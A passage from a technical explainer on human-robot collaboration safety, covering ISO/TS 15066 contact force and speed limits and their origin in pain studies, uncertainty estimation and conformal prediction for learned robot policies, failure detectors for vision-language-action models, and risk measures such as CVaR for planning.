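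| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

The specification allows the highest speed for free impact with the hand, because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. The masses it uses differ from anatomical ones. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, for example, but the specification uses 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For thighs and lower legs it uses the mass of the whole body, 75 kilograms, because someone standing on a leg can't pull it away.

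Hartmann and colleagues and Zanella and colleagues both report that the 2025 edition kept the 2016 limits unchanged. For a lighter robot of 5.5 kilograms, the speeds that Zanella and colleagues publish match those calculated from the table's inputs for the face and forearm, but are higher for the hand (about 2.0 metres per second rather than 1.39) and the chest (0.88 rather than 0.80). They don't explain the difference, and a designer would be wise to use the lower figures until someone does.

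In the last column, Zanella and colleagues depart from ISO. For clamping, the specification lowers the permitted force but still uses the mass of the body part as if it were free to move. For a hand, that gives a limit of 140 / √(0.577 × 75,000), or 0.67 metres per second. But a hand flat on a table can't recoil, so all the robot's energy goes into the tissue. The hand's mass should therefore be treated as effectively infinite, which raises μ to the full 15 kilograms and lowers the limit to 0.13 metres per second, about a fifth of the ISO figure. For the chest, the limit falls only from 0.27 to 0.23 metres per second, because 40 kilograms hardly recoils anyway. This seems to me the most consequential objection to the formula, because the hand is also the body part that people most often put between a robot and a table.

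Requiring measurement partly addresses this problem, because a robot that squeezes too hard should fail the test even if it passed the calculation.

The test covers only the places and postures the integrator chooses, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that choosing them takes experience. If a robot repeats a taught path, an experienced person can check the path for places where a hand might get trapped. A robot that runs a learned policy has no fixed path, so its integrator would have to test the worst posture the arm can reach or restrict the arm to tested postures.

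The robot's effective mass also depends on its posture and the direction of contact, so an arm hits harder in some directions than others. The ISO/TS 15066 estimate, half the total moving mass plus the payload, does not account for this. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious and reduced productivity, but in some configurations missed local effects that could endanger people. Calculating the mass for each posture and direction is more accurate, but it requires a good model of the arm and its payload, and a sensor that can detect where the contact will come from.

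### Where the force limits come from

The German Social Accident Insurance first searched the literature for data on injuries from mechanical loads, then commissioned a pain study from the University of Mainz. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the study, which tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. Vacuum mattresses and other supports kept each point still while a machine pressed a small plunger against it. The subject pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. Sensors recorded the total force and how the pressure was spread.

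The experiment measured only slow pressing, so the higher limits for impacts are based on a multiplier from earlier work. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the Mainz team concentrated on peak pressure, unlike other studies of similar scope. It describes the team's sample size as extraordinary for the field, and most impact experiments as too small to support limits for the whole body or even for single regions.

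Pain is a debatable measure to use when the aim is to prevent injury. Depending on the collision risk, DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows limits based on either the point where pressure becomes painful or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise. Pain is used because it normally comes before injury, so a contact that doesn't hurt shouldn't injure. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) states this as an assumption. Volunteers can report pain, but it would be unethical to injure them to find an injury threshold. Most injury data therefore come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises compared with skull fractures.

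The pain threshold also covers only the contact itself. A push that doesn't hurt can still knock someone off a step.

A more practical criticism is that none of the groups tested looks much like a factory's night shift, which includes 60-year-olds and people who already have sore wrists. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 adults aged 19 to 32 at two places on the body. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* had 40 subjects and found that pain began anywhere from 53 to 148 newtons per square centimetre at joints, muscles and nerves. Because that range is so wide, the limit a committee chooses matters a lot. A limit at the third quartile, one of the values that study calculates, would be above the pain threshold of three people in four.

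The German insurers responded by funding better data. In a follow-up by the research institute Fraunhofer IFF, a pendulum struck volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain. DGUV reports that limits for untested body parts came from a statistical grouping of body parts. Fraunhofer IFF (2019) acknowledged that no complete set of verified limits had existed when ISO published its specification, but after three studies it considered its own data sufficient for one. DGUV says that the standards committees have the results and will consider them in the next revision.

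The 2025 edition still kept the old numbers. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists 23 June 2025 as the start of work on a new document on biomechanical thresholds. Integrators will therefore keep using the 2016 limits for some time, even though better measurements have been available since 2019. The old limits may be cautious for some body parts and lax for others.

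### Sharp tools, hot parts, heavy loads and falls

A sharp object can injure someone with little force, so the standard limits pressure as well as force, and a contact has to satisfy both limits. If the clamping limits for a hand are 140 newtons and, for illustration, 200 newtons per square centimetre, pressure is the stricter limit when the contact area is below 0.7 square centimetres. A screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres could then press with at most 20 newtons. If the limit for impacts is twice as high, at 40 newtons, the robot's speed limit for contact with a freely moving hand falls from 1.35 to 0.19 metres per second. No useful speed would be slow enough for a needle, so the designer has to cover the point, retract it or keep people away.

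Zanella and colleagues propose that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres should allow twice the speed. This is true for the pressure limit, but the force limit still applies, so beyond some point more padding doesn't allow more speed. They also found no controllers in the literature that actively manage contact area. This gap matters for a robot that picks mixed parts out of a bin, because the sharpest thing it carries depends on which part it has picked and how it is holding it. An integrator can measure the gripper once but can't measure every part in every possible grip.

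Heat doesn't appear in either formula. A casting at 300 degrees can burn someone at a speed and force that PFL would permit. The 2025 edition refers to a separate standard for hot and cold surfaces, ISO 13732, and Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, likewise treat heat, sharp tools and clamping as hazards that need criteria of their own. If the part can't cool down first, the remaining choices are insulation, a guard or enough distance that nobody touches it. (A later section describes a cell that solders motors.)

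A heavier payload lowers the speed limits for free impact only moderately. Suppose the robot's 15 kilograms consist of 10 for the arm and 5 for the payload, and the payload increases to 25 kilograms. The limit for the chest falls from 0.54 to 0.41 metres per second, but the limit for the hand falls only from 1.35 to 1.33, because the hand's small mass dominates the formula. The limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

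Gravity is the bigger problem. A 25-kilogram load weighs 245 newtons, so if it comes to rest on somebody's hand, it exceeds the clamping limit of 140 newtons even when the robot is not moving. Stopping the robot would not reduce this force, so the robot has to lift the load again. If the gripper releases the load a metre above the floor, the load lands at 4.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving.

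A person who falls towards the robot breaks the assumptions of both methods. The distance formula is based on walking speed, but a body that drops half a metre in free fall reaches about 3 metres per second. If a person trips and moves towards the robot at that speed, the robot in the first example would need a separation of 1.77 metres, instead of 1.21, to stop in time. If the fall begins at 1.21 metres and sensing errors use up the fixed allowances, the person and robot collide after about a quarter of a second, while the robot is still moving at 0.57 metres per second.

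PFL does no better here, because its formula uses the speed at which the robot and person approach each other. By the formula, someone whose chest hits a stationary 15-kilogram arm at 3 metres per second would experience a force of roughly 1,570 newtons, more than five times the limit. Zanella and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a person runs into a stationary robot, and ask what the robot could do. Once a fall has started, the robot can do very little, but the designer can do more in advance by keeping the floor clear, parking tools so that they point away from people, and using the rounded edges and soft, wide surfaces that the 2025 edition lists as ways to make contact less harmful.

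### What caution costs

A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit has to move slowly, because it must assume that any contact will be with the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this assumption restricts a 5.5-kilogram arm to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if something could get trapped. The same arm could average about 1.5 metres per second near a chest that is free to move, if it could detect that it would hit the chest. They conclude that a robot aware of its surroundings could work more than ten times as fast within the same contact limits.

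The factor of ten comes from a calculation for an arm with no gripper and no payload, so a real workplace would probably gain less. The calculation also compares the most cautious design with one that has perfect information. A workplace can get much of the gain without advanced sensing by mounting the robot so that it can't reach anyone's head, or by leaving a gap wide enough for a hand wherever the arm approaches a surface. Many small firms prefer fixed limits because they are cheap and simple, and the equipment that would adapt them is not yet reliable enough.

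SSM has a different drawback. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that only avoid contact may halt or back away so often that working together becomes impossible. In a narrow aisle, a required distance of 1.41 metres could mean that every passer-by slows the robot down, even though few walk straight at it. Basing the distance on predicted human motion, which a later section covers, is meant to recover some of this time. For fast work, Hartmann and colleagues still expect SSM or an ordinary fence to work better than PFL. They also expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, which could discourage some companies from removing the fence.

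A designer can combine the two methods. The robot in the examples could run at 1.0 metre per second while everyone is at least 1.21 metres away, and slow to 0.54 metres per second, instead of stopping, when someone comes closer. The lower speed is acceptable for contact with a chest that is free to move but far too fast for contact with a face or a trapped hand, so the combination works only if the layout prevents those contacts or the robot can recognise them.

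If a robot speeds up when its cameras detect no head within reach, the cameras are part of a safety function. The uncertainty terms in the distance formula cover only some of the cameras' errors. They can allow for a network that places a person 25 centimetres too far away, for example by adding 30 centimetres, but not for a person the network fails to detect, because the robot then has no distance to put into the formula.

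## Estimating what the robot does not know

The distance formula includes a term for the uncertainty of a person's position. A scanner's manufacturer can measure this uncertainty in advance, but a camera network's error varies with the scene, so any fixed value will be too large for most scenes or too small for some. The alternative is to estimate the uncertainty for each scene while the robot is running.

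### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether training data can reduce them. More of the right data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

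Suppose a mobile robot approaches a pallet, and its camera shows only the shoulder and hip of a person behind the pallet. The robot's uncertainty about whether the person is about to step into the aisle is aleatoric, because the image doesn't contain the answer. A network trained on ten times as many images could still only estimate the probability. If a robot arm has to pick up a type of torque wrench that wasn't in its training data, its uncertainty about where to grip the wrench is epistemic, because a few dozen demonstrations would probably be enough to teach it the right place.

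The uncertainty in the pallet example is irreducible only for a robot with this one camera, since a second camera behind the pallet would show the person's feet. Training images probably also include few half-hidden people, so the network's odds may be wrong as well, and that part of the problem is epistemic. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Slowing down or looking from another angle helps with the hidden person but not with a wrench the arm doesn't know how to hold.

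Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two kinds:

Var(a | x, D) = E_θ[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | x, θ)]

Here a is the action, x is what the robot observes, D is the training data and θ stands for the network's weights. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread of actions within one network, averaged over those sets of weights. The second term, the epistemic part, is the spread between the networks' average actions.

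Three networks might fit the training data equally well. For the half-hidden person, each network steers either 0 or 60 centimetres to the side with equal probability, giving an average of 30 centimetres and a variance of 900 square centimetres. Because the averages agree, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the wrench, each network has a variance of only 1 square centimetre, but their average grip points are 2, 10 and 18 centimetres from the end of the handle. The variance between these averages is about 43 square centimetres, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. An engineer who looked at only one network would see its low variance and miss this uncertainty.

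### How the estimates are made

The most direct method is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Römer and colleagues adapted it to vision-language-action models (VLAs), most of which now generate actions by *flow matching*. The network starts from random numbers and moves them towards an action in small steps, computing a velocity (a direction and a distance) at each step. To compare two networks, the method follows one network's velocities and computes the velocity the other would give at each intermediate point. It squares the difference and multiplies the result by s / (1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the random start to 1 at the finished action, so disagreement near the end counts more. It then averages over steps, random starts and all pairs of networks. Römer and colleagues report that this detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points above existing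 methods.

Ensembles are expensive because they require training, storing and running several copies of a network that may have billions of parameters. The copies also learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

A method that needs less computation runs one network several times from different random starts and measures how much the resulting actions vary. Because the weights are fixed, this spread mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side will show a wide spread although both routes are fine, while a policy that repeats a memorised motion may show almost no spread even when the motion is wrong. In one of Lee and Har's simulated failures, the policy put a bowl where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) separates the overall variety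 of possible actions, which sampling measures, from the ambiguity along the one action that the network is generating. *LM-X* (2026) instead trains the policy to output a variance with each action, but cautions that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar conditions.

Lee and Har try to get the benefit of several networks from a single one by disturbing its weights:

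1. They add a small random matrix to selected weight matrices, which gives a slightly different network, and make four such variants.
2. They run the original and the four variants on the same observation, with the same random start, so that any difference between the actions comes from the weights.
3. They compute the variance of the five planned actions and average it over the latest five readings.
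4. The robot executes only the original network's action.

Where the training data determined the robot's behaviour, small changes to the model's weights should hardly alter its action. Engineers can also change the input, by slightly brightening or cropping the image, and check whether the action changes.

The method's performance depends heavily on the strength of the disturbance. The best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a real arm, and at 0.3 the real arm's failure scores were worse than chance. Lee and Har call the method training-free, which is true of the network, but they used ten failed runs to choose the strength for the real arm.

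Other detectors read the policy's internal features, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its output. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network, one or two layers deep, to turn these features into a failure score. This detector learns from complete runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run started to go wrong. On the processor tested, it added less than a thousandth of a second per decision, whereas sampling ten actions took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as sampling one.

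Failed runs are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs none, and instead combines two signals. The first is the distance between the current features and those in the training data, scaled by how much the training features vary. The second is the mismatch between successive plans. A VLA plans a series of actions, executes the beginning and then plans again. The new plan should roughly match the unused part of the old one, and persistent mismatch suggests a problem.

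The tests covered two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. On a block task with one of the VLAs, comparing plans worked better than measuring feature distance (0.92 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect). On a drawer task, feature distance worked better (0.90 against 0.83). Combining the signals scored 0.86 on the blocks and 0.91 on the drawer. This was worse than comparing plans alone on the blocks, but no single signal did well on nearly every task.

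Römer and colleagues warn against treating an unfamiliar scene as a sign of failure. A VLA may handle a new tablecloth without difficulty, and a detector that reacts to everything new would stop the robot unnecessarily. Lee and Har's results also show that novelty can be an unreliable sign of failure. One novelty detector scored 0.97 at telling failed runs from successful ones in one set of simulated tests but 0.54, barely better than chance, in another.

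### Calibration

All these methods produce numbers, and a large number means more uncertainty than a small one. None of them directly gives the probability that the robot is wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it gives 90 percent. To check this, an engineer groups held-out cases by stated probability and counts the correct answers. For an overconfident network that decides whether a zone is empty, the count might look like this (the numbers are invented):

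| Stated probability | Cases | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |
| 95% | 2,000 | 1,740 | 87% |
| 99% | 6,500 | 6,110 | 94% |

In the last row, the network was wrong 390 times, whereas a calibrated one would have been wrong 65 times. A designer who trusted the 99 percent figure would underestimate the error rate by a factor of six in the cases where the robot is most likely to move at full speed.

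The engineer can correct the output by reading 99 percent as 94, but the correction works only while conditions stay the same. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, note that uncertainty estimates often get worse when a robot works in conditions unlike those in its training data. A calibrated model can also be useless. If a zone is empty 98 percent of the time, a program that makes no use of the camera and always outputs "98 percent empty" is perfectly calibrated but never detects anyone.

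### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers, large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. For a network that estimates the distance to a person, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an estimate fits the truth, such as the error in centimetres.
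2. Collect n held-out cases with known distances and compute the score for each.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the allowed error rate.
4. For each new case, include every distance whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 5 percent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 22 centimetres and the network estimates 2.00 metres, the set runs from 1.78 to 2.22 metres, and a cautious planner would use 1.78.

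The 99 old scores, sorted by size, leave 100 places where a new score could fall: below the smallest, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, each place is equally likely. Ninety-five of them lie below the threshold, so the set contains the true distance with 95 percent probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, although a poor network will produce large sets.

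Because of the "n + 1" in the formula, low error rates require many cases. The threshold can be one of the n scores only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 cases for an error rate of 5 percent, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. With exactly that many cases, the threshold is the largest score. With fewer, k exceeds n and the formula sets the threshold to infinity. The set then contains every possible distance, including zero, so the robot can't move.

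If people enter the robot's zone ten times an hour, a single site would take more than eleven years of non-stop operation to record 999,999 entries. Someone would also have to determine the true distance for each one. Because the largest score sets the threshold, one wrongly labelled case could ruin the result.

The 95 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in twenty gives a true coverage of 91 percent or less by chance. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *CPNAV* by making the threshold stricter, so that the promised coverage holds for 99 percent of calibration sets. They used 500 calibration runs for a wheeled robot that searches buildings for objects such as a chair, and allowed error rates of 30 percent in simulation and 45 percent for the real robot. An error there means that the threshold rules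 out an action on a good route, which may cause only a detour. Such rates would be unacceptable in a function that protects people, and they show how far the method's everyday use is from an error rate of one in a million.

A robot also makes many decisions in a row. If each set contains the right answer 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all twenty sets in a series contain their right answers only 36 percent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Feliren and colleagues therefore treat a whole route as one case and score it by its worst step. They tested this on simulated robots that follow written directions through scanned buildings. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, coverage of whole routes was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

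### From "95 percent coverage" to "safe to act"

It is tempting to reason that the set has 95 percent coverage, nothing in the set is dangerous, and so the robot may act. Besides treating a 5 percent error rate as acceptable, this relies on three premises:

1. New cases resemble the calibration cases.
2. The average coverage also holds in the dangerous cases.
3. The score measures what causes harm.

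Resemblance here means what statisticians call *exchangeability*, the condition that shuffling the old cases and the new one does not change their joint probability. This condition often fails in factories, for example when an engineer calibrates in June and the robot works in December light, or when a supplier changes the colour of its packaging. Moving to another building can also break it. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated in one group of buildings and tested in another, coverage of whole routes fell below the target.

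*Weighted* conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that are more common where the robot now works than in the calibration set. If 10 percent of the calibration images were dim but 40 percent are dim on the night shift, each dim image gets a weight of 4 and each bright one a weight of two-thirds. The method needs a good estimate of how frequencies have changed, and it can't help with a condition that the calibration set lacks.

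*Adaptive* conformal prediction instead adjusts the working error rate after every case. With a target of 5 percent and a typical step size, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the prediction sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.05, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. But the robot has to find out the true outcome afterwards, and it has to make mistakes to learn from them. This is acceptable for forecasting when a pallet will arrive, but much less so when a miss could crush someone's hand.

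The second premise fails because good average coverage can hide poor coverage for one group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases involve a half-hidden person, and the prediction sets omit the correct answer in 250 of those 500 and in 250 of the other 9,500. Overall coverage is the promised 95 percent, but coverage for half-hidden people is 50 percent. Errors are likely to be concentrated in dangerous cases like these, because whatever makes a person hard to see also tends to make a collision more likely.

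The usual fix is *group-wise* calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group. Each group needs enough cases, so an error rate of one in a thousand for half-hidden people requires at least 999 images of half-hidden people. Someone also has to identify the groups in advance, and the robot has to recognise which group it is dealing with. This is a problem for half-hidden people because if the network misses the person altogether, the robot will apply the threshold for an empty aisle.

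None of these three versions corrects a badly chosen score. The error in centimetres treats overestimates and underestimates of distance alike, but underestimating a person's distance by 22 centimetres only wastes time, so a better score would count only overestimates. If the calibration set contains only people whom the network detected, the threshold covers errors in their position but leaves out everyone the network missed. For a robot policy, the usual label is whether the task succeeded, even though a robot can hit someone while completing its task.

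### Detecting failures in learned policies

Since 2025 several groups have used these tools to raise an alarm while a VLA's task is going wrong. Most calibrate the alarm threshold on successful runs, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. With an error rate of 5 percent, at most one successful run in twenty should trigger an alarm. The same threshold may catch nearly all failures or hardly any, and engineers can find out only by testing it on failed runs. To guarantee that the detector misses at most one failure in a thousand, an engineer would need at least 999 failed runs that resemble future failures.

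*SAFE*, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) and Lee and Har's method all rely on this kind of threshold. *SAFECAST* extends *SAFE* by changing the scene or the instruction, for example by adding a stray toy to the table or rewording the command. It then runs the policy again and uses those runs to train the detector and set its threshold.

| | *SAFE* | Lee and Har | Rajaprakash and colleagues |
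|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | π0.5 | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST |
| Simulated tests | 18 tasks; for each detector, 3 out of 10 or 1 out of 4 were new | 6,000 runs with changed positions, scenery or objects | Tabletop tasks under changed conditions |
| Real robot | Franka arm, 13 tasks, 780 runs | TM5-900 arm, one task, 50 test runs | Franka arm, mainly pick-and-place |
| What differed in the real tests | The task | The colour of a cup | Objects, tasks, clutter, light, starting position |

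A common measure of such detectors is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. On simulated tasks that it had not trained on, *SAFE* averaged 78 percent, compared with 74 percent for the best competing method. On the real arm, it reached 87 percent for familiar tasks but only 64 percent for new ones. *SAFE* attributes this to the real tasks being more diverse, so that their failures have less in common.

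Lee and Har's method reached 87 percent in simulation, compared with 81 percent for sampling actions. Its lowest score was 64 percent, in a set of tests where objects had moved and the policy succeeded in only a fifth of its runs. On the real arm it reached 86 percent, while a detector that recognises unfamiliar images reached 95 percent. The detector's lead is not very surprising, because the real-arm test used a single task and the only planned change was from a green cup to a black one.

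Assessing safety requires separate detection and false-alarm rates, but published figures often combine them. Lee and Har report "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. On the real arm, it was 82.5 percent across 20 failed and 30 successful runs. That score could mean that the detector caught 19 failures with nine false alarms, or 13 with none. The first result might make it a useful backup near people, but the second would let about a third of failures through. *SAFE* shows detection and false-alarm rates only as curves. For new tasks, its false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five sets of tests, as expected when new cases don't resemble the calibration cases.

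Rajaprakash and colleagues try to solve this problem, with mixed results. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The table compares the F1 scores of their method, *SAFE*, and a detector that always raises the alarm, averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Test | Always alarm | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
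| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

*SAFECAST* improves on *SAFE* in every row. But on the real arm with π0, both score lower than the permanent alarm, and *SAFECAST* still does at its most sensitive setting, with 0.67. The comparison somewhat favors the permanent alarm, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone, and the alarm's score implies that well over half of those runs failed. Still, a factory couldn't rely on a detector that performs like this. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still degrade under changes it was not prepared for.

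False alarms would also be a nuisance in production. The robot in the Siemens factory moved about 60 containers an hour. If each container counts as a run, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would stop the robot needlessly about three times an hour, and people soon learn to ignore or switch off such an alarm.

The timing of the warnings varies widely. On one set of simulated tasks, *SAFE* flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector had probably learned which starting scenes tend to end badly. That would be useful for deciding whether to start. In the examples that *SAFE* shows from the real arm, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. For the failures that Lee and Har's method caught on the real arm, the alarm came on average 51 percent of the way through the run. These alarms were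 computed from recorded data, so none of them stopped the arm.

A safety engineer can't tell from a percentage of the run whether there was time to react. The robot in the distance example needs 0.4 seconds to stop, so a warning has to come at least that long before contact. These studies measured how early their alarms came before a task failed, for example through a missed grasp, which may not hurt anyone. An alarm that comes before the failure can still be too late to prevent it, so *RESCUE* (2026) judges alarms by whether acting on them can still save the task.

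## Rules for choosing an action under uncertainty

A robot's planner needs a rule that turns probabilities and consequences into a choice of action. An alarm can warn that a task may be going wrong, and a calibrated model can estimate the probability, but the right action also depends on the consequences. If a mobile robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting somebody on its way down an aisle, driving on could be reckless or reasonable, depending on how bad the contact would be and what drawbacks the alternatives have.

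### Four rules and one choice

Suppose the robot is approaching a worker who is sorting boxes. The numbers below are invented. Losses are measured in seconds of production time, and the designer has converted the harm from contact with the worker into the same unit.

- If the robot keeps its speed, there is no delay. The probability of contact is 0.001, and a contact costs 1,000.
- If it slows down, the delay costs 2. The probability of contact is 0.0001, and a contact costs a further 200.
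- If it stops until the worker leaves, the delay costs 10 and there is no contact.

With Z for the total cost of an action, four widely used rules are:

1. *Lowest expected cost.* Choose the action with the smallest E[Z], the sum of all possible costs weighted by their probabilities.
2. *Chance constraint.* Exclude every action for which P(contact) is above a limit δ, then choose the one with the lowest expected cost from the rest.
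3. *Conditional value at risk (CVaR).* Choose the action with the smallest average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. As a formula, CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du. Here VaR_u(Z), the *value at risk*, is the smallest cost z for which P(Z > z) ≤ u.
4. *Worst case.* Choose the action with the smallest max Z.

| | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.0 | 2.02 | 10 | Keep speed |
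| Contact probability, limit 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 | Slow down |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 | 4 | 10 | Slow down |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 202 | 10 | Stop |

The CVaR figures can be checked by counting. In 10,000 passes at full speed, the worst 100 consist of ten contacts and 90 passes without contact, so their average cost is 10 × 1,000 / 100 = 100. If the robot slows down, the worst 100 consist of one pass with a cost of 202 and 99 with a cost of 2, so their average cost is (202 + 99 × 2) / 100 = 4.

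The expected-cost rule counts the rare collision as an average loss of one second per pass, which is less than the time lost by slowing down, so the robot would not slow down. The worst-case rule ignores probability, so the robot would stop even if the chance of contact at low speed were one in a billion. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, point out that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

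CVaR equals the expected cost when α is 100 percent and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. In this example, slowing down is the best choice for any α between 0.25 and 49 percent, so the designer doesn't have to choose α very carefully. Other decisions can be much more sensitive to α.

The probabilities matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the floor is slippery and the probability of contact after slowing down is really 0.001. The CVaR of slowing down is then 22, so the robot should stop. The contact limit also permits only stopping. A robot using the old estimate would still slow down under both rules, and neither rule would reveal the mistake.

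CVaR offers some protection against bad probability estimates. It equals the highest expected cost possible if each outcome could be up to 1/α times as likely as estimated, which is 100 times here. The CVaR of 4 for slowing down is therefore at least as high as the true expected cost, even if contact is a hundred times as likely as the designer thinks. But this protection covers only the expected cost. If the estimates are wrong, the true average over the worst 1 percent can still be far higher than 4.

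A planner often estimates these quantities from simulated runs, which may not include rare contacts. There is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 simulated passes at full speed include no contact, in which case the estimated CVaR would be zero and the robot would keep its speed. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which covers flight planning for a drone that works with people, reports looser bounds on CVaR than on the value at risk. The difference was larger further into the tail, because the CVaR calculation divides by the fraction of outcomes in the tail, which gets smaller.

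### Axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties any sensible measure of risk should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money, ρ(Z), to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs the robot may cause. This deposit is the measure of risk, and they propose six axioms that it should satisfy.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for the deposit |
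|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by that cost |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their deposits |
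| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if the costs rise and fall together | There is no discount if both robots fail in the same situations |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the costs and their probabilities count |

Some popular risk measures can lead a robot to choose the worse action. Engineers often add the variance to the expected cost to penalise unpredictable results, but this can violate monotonicity, the requirement that an option whose cost is never higher should not be rated as riskier. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability to one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so the robot would choose the second.

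A chance constraint does better, because requiring P(Z > 0) ≤ α is the same as requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0, and value at risk satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 0.8 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. At a level of 1 percent, the value at risk is zero for each robot. The chance of at least one loss from the pair is 1.6 percent, so the pair's value at risk is 1,000. An integrator could therefore get a hazardous job past a 1 percent limit by dividing it among enough robots. CVaR is 800 for each robot and about 1,006 for the pair, so it reflects the risk from each robot and gives no incentive to divide the job.

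The value at risk also doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. In the aisle example it is zero at full speed, and it would still be zero if the cost of a contact were a billion instead of 1,000. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not for events that vary in severity. Contact with a person varies in severity, from a nudge to the forearm to a blow to the face. Banking regulators faced a similar problem, and in 2014 the Basel Committee replaced the value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

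Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms, yet they lead to three different actions in the aisle. The axioms exclude incoherent measures but do not determine how cautious a robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn this from how people judge risk in the same kind of work, but it would then also learn people's mistakes about rare events.

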